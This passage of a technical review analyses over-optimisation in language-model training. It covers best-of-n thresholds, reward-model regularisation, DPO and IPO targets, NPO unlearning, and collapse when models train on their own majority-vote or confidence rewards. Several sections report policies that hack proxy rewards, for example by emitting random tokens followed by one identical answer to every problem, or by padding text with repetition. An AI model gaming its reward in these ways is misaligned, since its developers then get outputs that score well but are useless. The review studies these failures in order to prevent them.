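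Best-of-n is easier to analyse because it depends only on how quality varies with the proxy score. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, convert each score into a percentile u between 0 and 1. If answers at percentile u have an average quality of q(u), the expected quality of the best of n is

∫₀¹ q(u) · n · uⁿ⁻¹ du

They call the n at which expected quality peaks the *hacking threshold*. Suppose q(u) = u − 0.5u²⁰, so quality is highest near the 89th percentile and falls to 0.5 at the top. Expected quality is n/(n + 1) − 0.5n/(n + 20). It rises from 0.48 at n = 1 to 0.75 at n = 8, then drops to 0.57 at n = 100.

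Khalaf and colleagues state that, for any bounded measure of quality, expected quality either moves in one direction or turns exactly once as n increases, but this result needs the further condition that quality changes direction at most once as the score rises. Suppose answers are good if they score between the 40th and 90th percentiles or in the top 0.01%, and bad otherwise. The chance that the highest-scoring of n answers is good rises from 50% at n = 1 to 67% at n = 3, falls to 1% at n = 50, and is almost 100% at n = 100,000. Without the further condition, a search for the best n could settle on the wrong peak.

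Their algorithm, HedgeTune, finds the threshold from a sample of answers with both proxy and true scores. The true scores could come from a stronger judge that is impractical to use on every answer. HedgeTune can also tune soft best-of-n, which usually picks a high-scoring answer but leaves some chance for the others. In one artificial test where the proxy was wrong only for the top 5% of answers, tuned soft best-of-n still achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n from about 50 samples onwards.

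Khalaf and colleagues also ran a gold-reward experiment in which a quarter of the labels were wrong in some runs. Where over-optimisation occurred, the tuned methods stayed at the peak. Where the proxy consistently opposed the true reward, the best setting was to ignore the proxy and sample from the reference model. The calibration helps choose n, but it does not provide a KL budget for reinforcement learning.

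## Bounding the loss when learning from comparisons or unwanted examples

The loss can also leave training unbounded. Some losses used to train on comparisons or unwanted text keep falling as long as the model keeps changing, even after it has learned all it can from the examples.

### Scores that keep spreading

The Bradley–Terry loss never reaches zero, so it keeps pushing scores apart even on pairs that a reward model already ranks correctly. The size of its gradient with respect to the score gap g is σ(−g).

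Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, investigated where in the network this growth happens. A reward model represents the whole text as a list of numbers, called the hidden state, and multiplies it by the weights of a final layer to get a score. The score therefore equals the length of the weight vector times the length of the hidden state times the cosine of the angle between them. The weight vector's length stayed near its starting value of 1, while the distance between the hidden states of chosen and rejected answers grew and varied more from pair to pair. Hong and colleagues argue that this spread makes scores unreliable on unfamiliar text.

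Their remedy adds a penalty to the loss:

λ · (mean score of all answers in the batch)²

They trained reward models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on 51,200 comparisons and measured how well they agreed with a gold model. One ordinary reward model had a rank correlation with the gold model of 0.705 on new prompts, but 0.587 when the answers also came from unfamiliar language models. Reward models trained with the penalty agreed best with the gold model in all four test conditions. When they trained a policy against each kind of reward model, the gold reward stagnated in the second half of the ordinary run but kept rising in the penalised one.

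They also tested 8-billion-parameter reward models on RM-Bench, a set of answer pairs in which the hard pairs differ only subtly.

| Pairs | Ordinary loss | With penalty, λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | 47.8% | 55.7% |
| Normal | 74.0% | 72.5% |
| Easy | 88.4% | 81.9% |
| Overall | 70.1% | 70.0% |

The penalty improved accuracy on hard pairs but reduced it on easy ones. A policy trained with the penalised model wrote answers about 40% shorter and had a 7% higher win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0.

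However, the penalty does not bound the gap between scores. Scores of 100 and −100 average zero, so they incur no penalty. Hong and colleagues describe the penalty's gradient for each score as proportional to that score, but differentiating the squared mean gives the same gradient for every score in the batch, proportional to the batch mean.

The penalty does discourage the model from scoring every answer to one prompt high and every answer to another low, which the Bradley–Terry loss allows. Over random batches, the penalty's expected value is the squared overall mean plus the variance of the pairs' average scores divided by the number of pairs, so it rises when those averages differ more. This effect may explain part of the benefit, though the experiments don't isolate it.

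A hinge loss, max(0, m − g), is zero once the gap g reaches a margin m, so it gives no further incentive to widen the gap. It sometimes beat the Bradley–Terry loss on answers from unfamiliar models, but did not beat the penalty.

### How DPO turns the policy into a reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on the comparisons themselves. Rafailov and colleagues derive it from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

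r(x, y) = β log( π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β log Z(x)

Z is hard to compute, but it is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from another. Let h be the change in the log-odds of the chosen answer over the rejected one since training began:

h = log( π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen) ) − log( π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected) )

The difference in reward is then βh, and putting it into the Bradley–Terry loss gives DPO's loss:

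−log σ(βh)

Each update raises the log-probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with weight βσ(−βh). The weight shrinks as the model learns the pair, and Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without it could cause the model to degenerate. But the weight shrinks slowly when β is small. At β = 0.1, σ(−βh) falls to 0.018 only at h = 40, when the odds of the chosen answer over the rejected one have grown by a factor of about 2 × 10¹⁷.

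### When one answer always wins

*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2023) identified a case in which β offers no protection. Suppose the reference model gives answers A and B equal probability. If people prefer A 80% of the time, the Bradley–Terry formula gives a score gap of log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39. The best policy has h = 1.39/β, so the odds of A are 4 to 1 at β = 1 and about a million to one at β = 0.1.

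If A wins every comparison, the required gap is infinite. It remains infinite when divided by β, so the best policy gives B zero probability however strong the penalty is.

This case is common because many datasets contain only one comparison of each pair. Even if 80% of people would choose A, a single vote gives the winner a 100% preference rate. Training approaches the extreme slowly. If each pair had its own adjustable log-odds, h would grow roughly as log(steps)/β, so at β = 0.1 every tenfold increase in steps would add about 23 to h.

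A separate reward model has the same infinite target but usually fits the data imperfectly. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) reports Azar and colleagues' view that removing the reward model removes an important source of regularisation.

### IPO's finite target

Azar and colleagues' alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), changes the reward. In the framework of *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), RLHF and DPO pass the preference probability through the inverse of the sigmoid, which goes to infinity as the probability approaches 1, while IPO uses the probability unchanged. Under IPO, an answer's reward is therefore its average probability of beating an answer drawn from a fixed comparison policy, which lies between 0 and 1 (*Explicit Preference Optimization*, 2025).

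Let P(y) be that average chance for answer y. The formula for the best policy gives h = (P(A) − P(B))/β for any pair. If the comparison policy picks A and B equally often and A always beats B, A has an average of 0.75, because it ties with itself half the time. B has an average of 0.25. The target is therefore

h = 0.5/β = 1/(2β)

The loss can reach this target without estimating P. Train h towards 1/β when the first answer of a pair wins and towards 0 when it loses, and count each comparison in both orders. The two errors add up to

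(h − 1/β)² + h² = 2(h − 1/(2β))² + 1/(2β²)

The last term is constant, so minimising the sum is the same as minimising IPO's loss:

(h − 1/(2β))²

At β = 0.1, the target is h = 5. If A and B start out equally likely, A becomes 148 times as likely as B, which gives it a 99.3% probability when the choice is between the two. If h overshoots to 6, the gradient reverses and moves it back toward 5. If B sometimes wins, the target is smaller, in proportion to A's win rate minus B's.

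| Share of comparisons A wins | Odds of A under DPO, β = 0.1 | Odds of A under IPO, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| 80% | 1 million to 1 | 20 to 1 |
| 99% | 9 × 10¹⁹ to 1 | 134 to 1 |
| 100% | Infinite | 148 to 1 |

A finite target can also be too small. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that IPO can fit a pair perfectly and still rank it wrongly if the reference model gives the rejected answer a much higher probability than the preferred one. At β = 0.1, this happens when the rejected answer starts out more than 148 times as likely as the preferred one. Such ratios are common for long texts, where small differences at each token multiply.

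### Probability that leaves the data

IPO limits the ratio between two answers' probabilities, but not how far each probability moves from its starting value. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that both DPO and IPO control only the odds within a pair.

*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) turns this into a counterexample with three answers. The reference model gives A and B a probability of 0.5 each and never produces C, so C never appears in the comparisons. If A always wins and β = 0.1, IPO requires only that A be 148 times as likely as B. The following policies both meet this requirement.

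| Policy | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays on the data | 99.3% | 0.7% | 0% |
| Leaves the data | 14.8% | 0.1% | 85.1% |

Both policies have the same loss, but the second has an infinite KL divergence from the reference model and usually produces an answer that nobody has judged. If the reference model gave C a probability of one in a million instead of zero, the divergence would still be about 11 nats. Song and colleagues construct a similar example for DPO, even when its implied reward is accurate on the data.

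The loss allows the second policy, but training won't necessarily produce it. If each answer had its own raw score, updates from these comparisons would raise A's, lower B's and leave C's unchanged, so C would become less likely. But in a neural network the answers share weights, so an update can also raise C's score as a side effect. Studies of DPO have repeatedly found that the probabilities of chosen and rejected answers both fall, so other text becomes more likely.

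That text may be better or worse. Song and colleagues give an example in which both answers in the data become less likely, and shared features correctly lead DPO to the best answer, which is not in the data.

With online sampling, the policy generates its own outputs during training, so if it starts to produce C, C appears in the samples and incurs a large KL penalty. Song and colleagues show that this penalty keeps the KL divergence finite, provided the rewards are bounded. A reward model that gave C an unbounded score could still lead the policy to produce C.

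Hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO) combines the two approaches by adding a KL penalty to DPO's loss. The penalty is measured on fresh samples, which need no labels. The comparison with DPO used the task of summarising Reddit posts, with three runs per setting and GPT-4 as the judge.

| Model size | DPO win rate | HyPO win rate | DPO KL (nats) | HyPO KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion | 42.2% | 46.4% | 44.9 | 27.1 |
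| 2.8 billion | 44.4% | 50.5% | 69.0 | 49.0 |

HyPO's win rate was still lower than those reported for PPO in earlier work. In a chat experiment with Llama 3 8B, DPO lowered the score on the MT-Bench conversation test from 8.10 to 7.75, whereas HyPO lowered it only to 8.09.

### Over-optimisation without a separate reward model

DPO and IPO have no separate proxy for the policy to exploit, yet both can over-optimise. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the Reddit summarisation data. They used DPO, IPO and SLiC, which applies a hinge loss to βh, with seven values of β to cover a wide range of KL divergences. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

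As the KL divergence grew, win rates rose and then fell under all three losses. In the runs with weak KL constraints, most models performed best within the first quarter of a single pass through the data, then got worse as the divergence kept rising. This decline began before the models had started a second pass, so repeated exposure to the same examples cannot explain it.

Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning, R = d(a − b·log d), also fitted these results when win rate replaced gold reward. Its typical error was half that of a quadratic in KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, the form they fitted to best-of-n sampling, did about as well, so the data support a rise and then a fall in win rate more firmly than they support any exact formula.

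The 1-billion-parameter model began to over-optimise almost immediately. IPO kept the divergence lower than the other losses did and was less prone to decline, and at 6.9 billion parameters it showed little or no over-optimisation. DPO and SLiC performed similarly, even though SLiC's loss becomes flat once βh reaches 1, so an infinite target cannot be the whole cause of over-optimisation. One difference between SLiC and IPO is that SLiC stops widening a gap once it reaches the margin, whereas IPO also narrows gaps that updates on other pairs have widened too far.

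Penalising length did not remove the problem and may have made it worse. Within each model size, neither the training loss nor the accuracy of the implied reward was clearly related to the win rate, so engineers cannot use them to choose a checkpoint. A drop in the probability of the chosen answers was also an unreliable warning, because performance at first improved as that probability fell.

### Repeated rounds of training

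Developers often use a trained policy to generate the next round of comparisons, and sometimes make it the new reference model too. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can undo IPO's bound. In the two-answer example, each round at β = 0.1 adds 5 to the log-odds if the reference model is always the latest policy. The odds are 148 to 1 after one round and 22,000 to 1 after two, and they keep growing.

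When preferences are consistently ranked, fully refreshing the reference provably makes the policy collapse onto the top answer. Keeping part of the original reference prevents complete collapse, but the policy can still come arbitrarily close to it if β is small enough.

Preferences can also form a cycle, as in rock, paper, scissors. Suppose each answer beats the next with probability 0.5 + a. Let λ be the share of sampling that comes from the current policy, and let α run from 0 for a fixed reference model to 1 for one that is always replaced. Near an even split between the three answers, the policy oscillates without settling if

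α² + a²λ² / (3β²) > 1

When a = 0.3, the reference is fixed and all samples come from the current policy, the left side is 3 at β = 0.1 and 0.75 at β = 0.2. A stronger penalty therefore stops the oscillation near the even split, and mixing in older samples can also stop it.

Chen and colleagues ran the update formula for 3,000 rounds on preferences built from human ratings of four answers per prompt. In the 118 cases with cyclic preferences, oscillation grew with weaker penalties and more self-reference, while in the 4,924 cases with consistent rankings, variety fell sharply. They did not retrain a language model in each round, so the experiment tests the formula more than the behaviour of large networks. They found the same two kinds of instability when they analysed DPO.

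### Pushing unwanted text away

Unlearning is meant to remove the influence of particular training examples, such as private records or copyrighted books, without retraining the model from scratch. The simplest method, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training by lowering log π(y | x) for each text y in a *forget set*. This loss has no lower bound because a log-probability can decrease without limit.

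Training against unwanted text keeps pushing at nearly full strength even as the model comes to produce that text only rarely, and the resulting changes to shared weights can damage everything else the model does.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, obtain a gentler loss by dropping the chosen answer from DPO. With u = π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x), the negative preference optimisation (NPO) loss is

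(2/β) · log(1 + u^β)

This cannot fall below zero. Since the gradient of u is u times the gradient of log π, differentiating gives the gradient-ascent update multiplied by

W = 2u^β / (1 + u^β) = 2π^β / (π^β + π_ref^β)

At the start u is 1, so W is 1 and NPO and gradient ascent make the same update. With β = 1, W falls to 0.18 when the text is a tenth as likely as before and to 0.02 when it is a hundredth as likely. With β = 0.1, W falls to 0.18 only when the text is ten billion times less likely. As β approaches zero, W approaches 1 and NPO approaches gradient ascent.

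Suppose each unweighted update lowers the text's log-probability by 1 nat. If we treat the steps as continuous, the total drop at β = 0.1 is as follows.

| Updates | Drop under gradient ascent (nats) | Drop under NPO (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 8 |
| 100 | 100 | 29 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 53 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 76 |

NPO slows down a great deal, but each tenfold increase in updates still adds about 23 nats. The model keeps moving because W never becomes zero and no finite change to the model reaches the loss's lower limit. Zhang and colleagues prove the same contrast for logistic regression with nearly unrelated forget examples, where the weights drift in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent and to the logarithm of that number under NPO. Zhang and colleagues consider some divergence "perhaps unavoidable" when the aim is to reverse earlier training.

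They tested both methods on TOFU, a benchmark of questions about 200 invented authors, using Llama-2-7B-chat. *Forget quality* is the p-value of a statistical test comparing the unlearned model with one trained without the deleted authors. They counted a value above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting, though it shows only that the test found no clear difference between the two models. *Model utility* measures general ability and knowledge that the model should keep.

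When the task was to forget 1% of the authors, gradient ascent reached its best forget quality at the sixth update, then deteriorated drastically. At 5%, only NPO-based methods passed the forget-quality threshold of 0.05. At 10%, only NPO combined with a *retain loss* (ordinary training on the remaining data) passed it while preserving most of the model's utility. The model trained this way answered questions about forgotten authors with fluent but wrong sentences, whereas models trained with gradient ascent often produced gibberish.

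NPO's forget quality reached a plateau and stayed there, but the learning rate also declined over the ten passes through the data, which may have helped keep it stable. A longer run could drift further.

The weight on the retain loss needs tuning. When forgetting 10% of the authors, raising the weight from 0 to 2 improved both utility and forget quality, while raising it to 5 improved utility further but reduced forget quality. With weights of 5 and 12, NPO passed the threshold even when forgetting 50% and 90% of the authors, with utility above 0.55. Zhang and colleagues left to future work the question of whether adversarial prompts could recover the supposedly forgotten text.

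## When the model supplies its own reward

A reward bounded between 0 and 1 can still make a policy collapse if the policy's own outputs determine which answers earn it. Developers use such *self-generated rewards* when they lack reference answers, which are expensive to produce and become harder to obtain as models approach expert ability.

The most common way for a model to supply its own reward is a majority vote. The model solves a problem several times, and each completion gets a reward of 1 if it reaches the most frequent final answer and 0 otherwise. A *confidence reward* scores a completion by the probabilities the model assigned to its tokens, for example by averaging their log-probabilities. Both rest on the assumption that a model's frequent or confident answers tend to be correct.

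A model can improve greatly when trained without any labels. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) cites a run in which a 7-billion-parameter maths model's majority answer went from being correct on 66.4% of MATH-500 problems to 85.2%.

### The push from a majority vote

Suppose a policy answers a question that has two possible answers, A and B. It gives A the probability p = σ(z) and draws three answers. The derivative of an answer's log-probability with respect to the logit z is 1 − p for A and −p for B. The update to z multiplies each drawn answer's reward by the derivative for that answer and averages over the three draws.

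| Answers drawn | Probability | Update to z | Probability × update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three A | p³ | 1 − p | p³(1 − p) |
| Two A, one B | 3p²(1 − p) | ⅔(1 − p) | 2p²(1 − p)² |
| One A, two B | 3p(1 − p)² | −⅔p | −2p²(1 − p)² |
| Three B | (1 − p)³ | −p | −p(1 − p)³ |

The two middle rows cancel. The other two add up to p(1 − p)(p² − (1 − p)²), and since p² − (1 − p)² equals 2p − 1, the average push is

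F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, derives this formula and shows that subtracting the group's mean reward only multiplies it by 2/3. GRPO, which also divides by the standard deviation, multiplies it by √2. The table compares the push with p(1 − p), the push from a fixed reward of 1 for answer A.

| Probability of A | Push from majority vote | Push from fixed reward |
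|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | −0.048 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.048 | 0.24 |
| 0.9 | 0.072 | 0.09 |
| 0.99 | 0.0097 | 0.0099 |

The extra factor 2p − 1 is A's lead over B. If A is correct but starts at probability 0.4, training moves the policy away from it. At 0.5 the average update is zero, but a chance imbalance in the first few draws is enough to move the policy towards A or B.

With a step size of 1, an answer that starts with probability p = 0.6 reaches 0.9 after about 22 updates and 0.99 after about 122. The average reward rises from 0.76 to 0.99 over the same period, whether the answer is right or wrong. The reward is bounded and the updates shrink as p approaches 1, but the policy still collapses onto the answer that held the majority at the start.

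A KL penalty with a fixed reference model still stops an answer's odds from growing by more than a factor of exp(1/β), but at β = 0.1 the answer's probability can rise from 0.6 to 0.99997. This cap disappears if the latest policy replaces the reference model after every round. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) proves that the policy then converges to the initial majority answer, provided the majority answer never changes and each update raises its probability.

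Drawing more answers makes the majority vote more consistent but not necessarily more accurate. If the model gives the correct answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer otherwise, the majority is wrong 65% of the time with three draws and about 98% of the time with 101. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates two sources of error. The error from having few draws shrinks exponentially as draws are added, but the error that arises when the model's most common answer is wrong remains, and in general nobody can detect it without outside information.

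### Gains, then a fall

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on majority votes over 32 answers per problem. They used three sets of maths problems for training and tested the model on separate competition problems. Peak accuracy was about double the starting model's with all three training sets, and with two of them it matched the peak from training on correct answers.

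The third set held the 17,398 problems released with the DAPO recipe. Accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then fell, whereas training on correct answers kept improving the model. As accuracy fell, the self-generated reward and the KL divergence from the starting model both jumped. By the end, the model was writing essentially random tokens followed by the same final answer to nearly every problem. This earns the full reward because identical answers always agree. In *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model that answers "0" to every maths problem.

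The run had a KL penalty, but its coefficient was only 0.001. By the formula above, that would allow an answer's odds to grow by a factor of e^1000.

Shafayat and colleagues tried three remedies. First, they stopped training early. Accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on every test set, so they needed correct answers for only 1% of the training problems to choose a good checkpoint. Second, they collected all the majority votes from the starting model and kept them as fixed labels. Training then stayed stable and reached similar accuracy, which suggests that updating the labels during the run added risk for little benefit. Finally, they trained on only the easiest third of the problems, which delayed the decline enough for accuracy to keep improving over three passes.

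He et al. compared five self-generated rewards on a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on the DAPO problems. Accuracy rose and then fell with all five, but the outputs deteriorated in different ways.

| Reward | What earns a high score | How training failed |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Agreement with the most frequent answer | Gradual decline |
| Self-certainty | Next-token predictions far from uniform | Gradual decline |
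| Probability | High product of token probabilities | Answers became too short |
| Trajectory-level entropy | High average log-probability | Repetitive text |
| Token-level entropy | Low average uncertainty per token | Repetitive text |

A reward equal to the product of token probabilities favours short answers, because every extra token lowers the product. Averaging over tokens removes this bias, but a model can then raise its reward by padding the text with predictable repetition.

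The team also varied the sampling temperature, the batch size, the KL penalty and the number of answers per problem. Nearly every setting ended in decline, and the most stable combination lasted about 1,000 steps.

How long a model can train on its own rewards before collapsing may indicate how much it would gain from ordinary reinforcement learning. He and colleagues define the *model collapse step* as the point at which fewer than 1% of the self-generated rewards match the true ones. Models that collapsed later gained more from training on correct answers, but the study covered only seven models, a small sample for a general predictor. With settings chosen to speed up collapse, the models collapsed after 14 to 195 steps, and the test used 5.6 times fewer tokens than full training. They describe the test as free of labels, but finding the exact step still requires some reference answers,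 because the definition compares the model's rewards with true ones.

### Why wrong votes can still help

The formula for one question cannot explain why training on majority votes sometimes corrects a wrong majority. When He and colleagues trained on 25 problems one at a time, using trajectory-level entropy as the reward, the model's most likely answer changed between right and wrong on only three. But when they trained on single problems whose highest-scoring answers were mostly wrong, the model learned to solve two other problems it had previously got wrong.

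Wilson and colleagues explain such transfer by the combined effect of all the problems in a batch. The problems all update the same weights, and at practical batch sizes a problem's own update accounted for less than 1% of the change in its output. If different problems' labelling errors push the weights in unrelated directions, the errors mostly cancel while the useful parts of the updates add up. Quadrupling the number of problems in a batch then quadruples the useful part but only doubles the combined effect of the errors.

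If each label is flipped independently with probability ε < 1/2, the average update keeps its direction and its size is multiplied by 1 − 2ε. Flipping 30% of labels therefore leaves 40% of the original size. In the experiments, randomly flipping up to 30% of labels left the direction intact, but flipping the same share by one rule for all problems, which targeted the longest correct answers and the shortest incorrect ones, destroyed it.

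Majority-vote errors behaved like random flips on all five models tested. In one run's first batch, 76 problems had a wrong majority answer, and the combined update still raised the expected true reward on 82% of them. Wilson and colleagues found this agreement between majority-vote and true-label updates at every checkpoint they examined, but training on correct answers still gave better final results. They expect majority votes to fail when many problems share an error, such as a widely held misconception.

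### Why more problems make collapse likelier

Larger batches help errors cancel, but a larger training set can make collapse more likely. He et al. trained on random subsets of 32 to 16,384 DAPO problems, each time for 600 steps with 32 problems per batch. Runs with 128 or fewer problems stayed stable. With 512 or more, the self-generated reward rose while the true reward fell. Repeating the runs with 32, 128 and 512 problems using three random seeds produced the same pattern. The model trained on each problem 600 times in the 32-problem set, but only about once in the 16,384-problem set.

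Ding explains the effect with a model of N two-answer problems. Problem i has the logit

z_i = u_i + λv

where u_i belongs to that problem alone and v is shared by all of them. In a language model, v could be a preference for a certain answer format or for a particular number. The coefficient λ sets how strongly v affects each answer. With step size η, the average change per step is

Δz_i = (η/N) · F(z_i) + ηλ² · (average of F over all problems)

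The first term is divided by N because each problem appears in only a small share of the batches. The second is not, because every batch updates v.

Suppose the model gives A a probability of 0.6 on half the problems and 0.4 on the other half, where it favours B. The pushes are 0.048 and −0.048, which average zero, so v stays still. If chance then raises every logit by 0.2, the probabilities of A become 0.65 and 0.45, and the average push becomes +0.021, which moves every problem further towards A. If the two halves had started at 0.9 and 0.1, the same shift would have produced an average push of −0.008, which would have reversed the shift.

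The boundary lies where F stops increasing with z. A shared shift grows while the probabilities are between 0.21 and 0.79 and shrinks once they are outside that range. Training on each problem gradually moves its probability out of the unstable range. With more problems this takes longer, so a shared shift has more time to grow. If it grows large enough to reverse the problems that favoured the other answer, the policy ends up giving one answer to everything. This happens above a critical number of problems, roughly

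N_c ≈ log(1/δ) / (λ² · log(F_max / F_start))

Here δ is the size of the initial chance shift, F_start is the push at the starting probability, and F_max is the largest possible push, 0.096, which occurs at p = 0.79. Doubling λ cuts the critical number to about a quarter.

In simulations with λ = 0.1, the critical number was 536 when the favoured answers started at 0.62, and 8,740 when they started at 0.75. When they started at 0.80 or higher, no problem's answer changed, even with 16,384 problems. Batch size mattered little. A sixteenfold increase raised the critical number only from 355 to 765. Drawing more answers per problem helped somewhat. With GRPO, going from 3 to 16 answers raised the critical number from 548 to 1,557.

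Ding then trained small Transformers to decide whether the first three of six digits had a larger sum than the last three. In the plain network, a change to the weights could easily shift all the answers together. With one starting model, none of the 6 runs on 16 problems collapsed, but all 6 runs collapsed at each tested number of problems from 512 upwards. A second design ran the network on the digits in both orders and subtracted one output from the other, which cancels any shift common to all inputs. None of its 168 runs collapsed. When Ding added back a strong shared bias, 335 of 336 runs collapsed. This is good evidence that collapse onto one answer requires something that moves all the answers together.

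The theory is much less reliable at predicting whether a particular network will collapse. Measurements taken before training ranked the runs well by risk, but they predicted the usual outcome correctly in only 71% of cases, while always predicting collapse would have been right in 73%. For one network, the theory predicted almost no growth in the shared shift, yet 17 of its 42 runs collapsed. This is partly because the links between problems change during training in some networks. Ding did not test a pretrained language model, so the theory remains only a plausible explanation for He and colleagues' threshold.

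One countermeasure is an *entropy bonus* on the answers pooled across a batch. It lets the policy become certain about each problem but penalises giving the same answer to all of them. In theory, a weight above 0.5 always suppresses the shared shift. In the plain Transformer, 7 of 8 runs collapsed without the bonus, and none of 24 did with a weight of 0.5 or more.

Accuracy still fell to about chance with the bonus. The networks gave both answers about equally often, but chose between them by an arbitrary rule that had little to do with the sums. Suppressing one shared direction had allowed another to dominate. A bonus of this kind also trains the networks in the wrong direction when the true answers are very unevenly distributed.

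### How strong a bonus must be

Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, calculate how strongly a reward or loss must favour variety to prevent collapse on a single problem. They call any term that favours variety "exploration" and find three regimes as its coefficient c increases. When c is below a lower boundary, a policy can settle only by collapsing. When c is above an upper boundary, it can settle only where it still gives a variety of answers. Between the boundaries, the outcome depends on the starting policy.

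One such exploration term pulls the policy towards equal probabilities for all n answers. Suppose an answer's reward is the probability that another sample agrees with it. If an answer's probability rises slightly above 1/n, the reward pushes it up by 1/n times the rise, and the exploration term pulls it back by c times the rise. Equal probabilities are therefore stable only if c exceeds 1/n.

The upper boundary is n/(4(n − 1)), so with ten answers the boundaries are 0.10 and 0.28. Between them, the coefficient needed to prevent collapse depends on how probable the leading answer already is. If the other nine are equally likely, it is 0.18 when the leading answer has a probability of 0.2, and 0.23 when it has a probability of 0.3. Exploration added at the start therefore needs the smallest coefficient.

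Another option is a bonus for rare answers. It adds c · (−log s) to the reward, where s is the share of the group that gave the same answer. Consider a group of G samples in which all but one agree. Each majority answer earns 1 − c·log((G − 1)/G), and the odd one out earns c·log G. The rare answer earns more, so training favours it, only if

c > 1 / log(G − 1)

For a group of 16, the threshold is 0.37 if developers add the bonus to the reward before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. If they add it afterwards, the division has already increased the majority's lead from 1 to G/√(G − 1), or 4.1 for a group of 16, so a nearly collapsed policy needs a coefficient of 1.53. A policy that still gives varied answers needs 0.94 to 1.07, depending on how many answers are possible. For groups of 8 to 64, such a policy needs roughly two to three times the coefficient that works before the division.

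To test these thresholds, Hwang and Hwang trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B for 200 steps on 128 MATH-500 problems, half of which started with a wrong majority answer. They used groups of eight, for which the theory predicts a threshold of 0.51 before the division and 1.38 after it. They counted a problem as collapsed if at least 95% of its answers were identical. Without a bonus, 66% to 79% of the problems that did not start nearly unanimous collapsed. A bonus of 0.6 added before the division reduced this to at most 2%. The same bonus added after the division had almost no effect, and 62% to 77% collapsed. The measured thresholds were in line with the predictions, lying between 0.45 and 0.6 before the division and between 1.2 and 1.8 after it.

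Preventing collapse made the samples more likely to include a correct answer. When the bonus was applied before the division, at least one of 32 answers was correct on 71.0% of problems, compared with 56.1% without a bonus. But the bonus removed most of the gain in single-attempt accuracy that the majority vote had produced. Accuracy rose from 35.4% before training to 48.1% without the bonus, but only to 36.5% with it.

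The extra variety helps only if something can pick out the correct answers. When a separate reward model chose one of 32 answers, accuracy was 56.9% for the model trained with the bonus and 52.6% for the model trained without it. The untrained model did better than both, at 60.3%. This experiment gives a developer with a good selector no reason to train on majority votes.

Hwang and Hwang also prove that, on a single problem, exploration that treats all answers alike never changes their order. Such exploration can keep a correct minority answer available but cannot make it the majority answer.

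### Small problem sets and outside checks

The strongest case for self-generated rewards is *test-time training*, in which a model adapts to the problems it has to answer without seeing their solutions. The problem sets are usually small. When He and colleagues trained on 40 AMC competition problems, the self-generated and true rewards rose and levelled off together, and accuracy also improved on a separate competition. They then tested an extreme case of 32 problems, almost all of which had a wrong majority answer at the start. The model settled on wrong answers to those problems, but its accuracy on other competitions still improved.

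Shafayat and colleagues likewise saw no collapse on the 30 problems of AIME 2024. They suggest that the model soon settles on one answer to each problem, after which the reward produces no further updates. The improvement over a majority vote among the untrained model's answers was limited, so a developer should weigh the two options before paying for training.

For larger problem sets, the evidence favours a reward that does not depend on the policy's own preferences. The most direct evidence is Shafayat and colleagues' comparison on the DAPO problems, in which training on correct answers kept improving the model after training on majority votes had started to fail.

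Without reference answers, a program may still be able to check part of the work. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Röhrich and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to turn each solution into a short Python program, runs the program, and compares the result with the stated answer. Solutions that pass get extra votes. For example, if five solutions give a wrong answer and three give the right one, the right answer wins by six votes to five if only those three pass and each counts double.

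With Qwen-2.5-Math-1.5B, this raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 15.8% with a plain majority vote to 20.8%, and on MATH-500 from 73.0% to 74.6%. The gain was larger on the harder test, where the majority is more often wrong. These runs trained on small test sets, where plain voting is usually stable anyway, so they give weaker evidence that the check prevents a late collapse than that it produces better labels.

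He and colleagues tested a longer run on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Solutions are hard to find but can be checked with simple arithmetic. The model judged its own solutions. Its judgements became less accurate around step 200 as the policy began to exploit them, then recovered, while the true reward kept rising. The result depended on the model's ability to follow the checking instructions. A 1.7-billion-parameter base model succeeded with only one of two prompts, while the instruction-tuned version succeeded with both.

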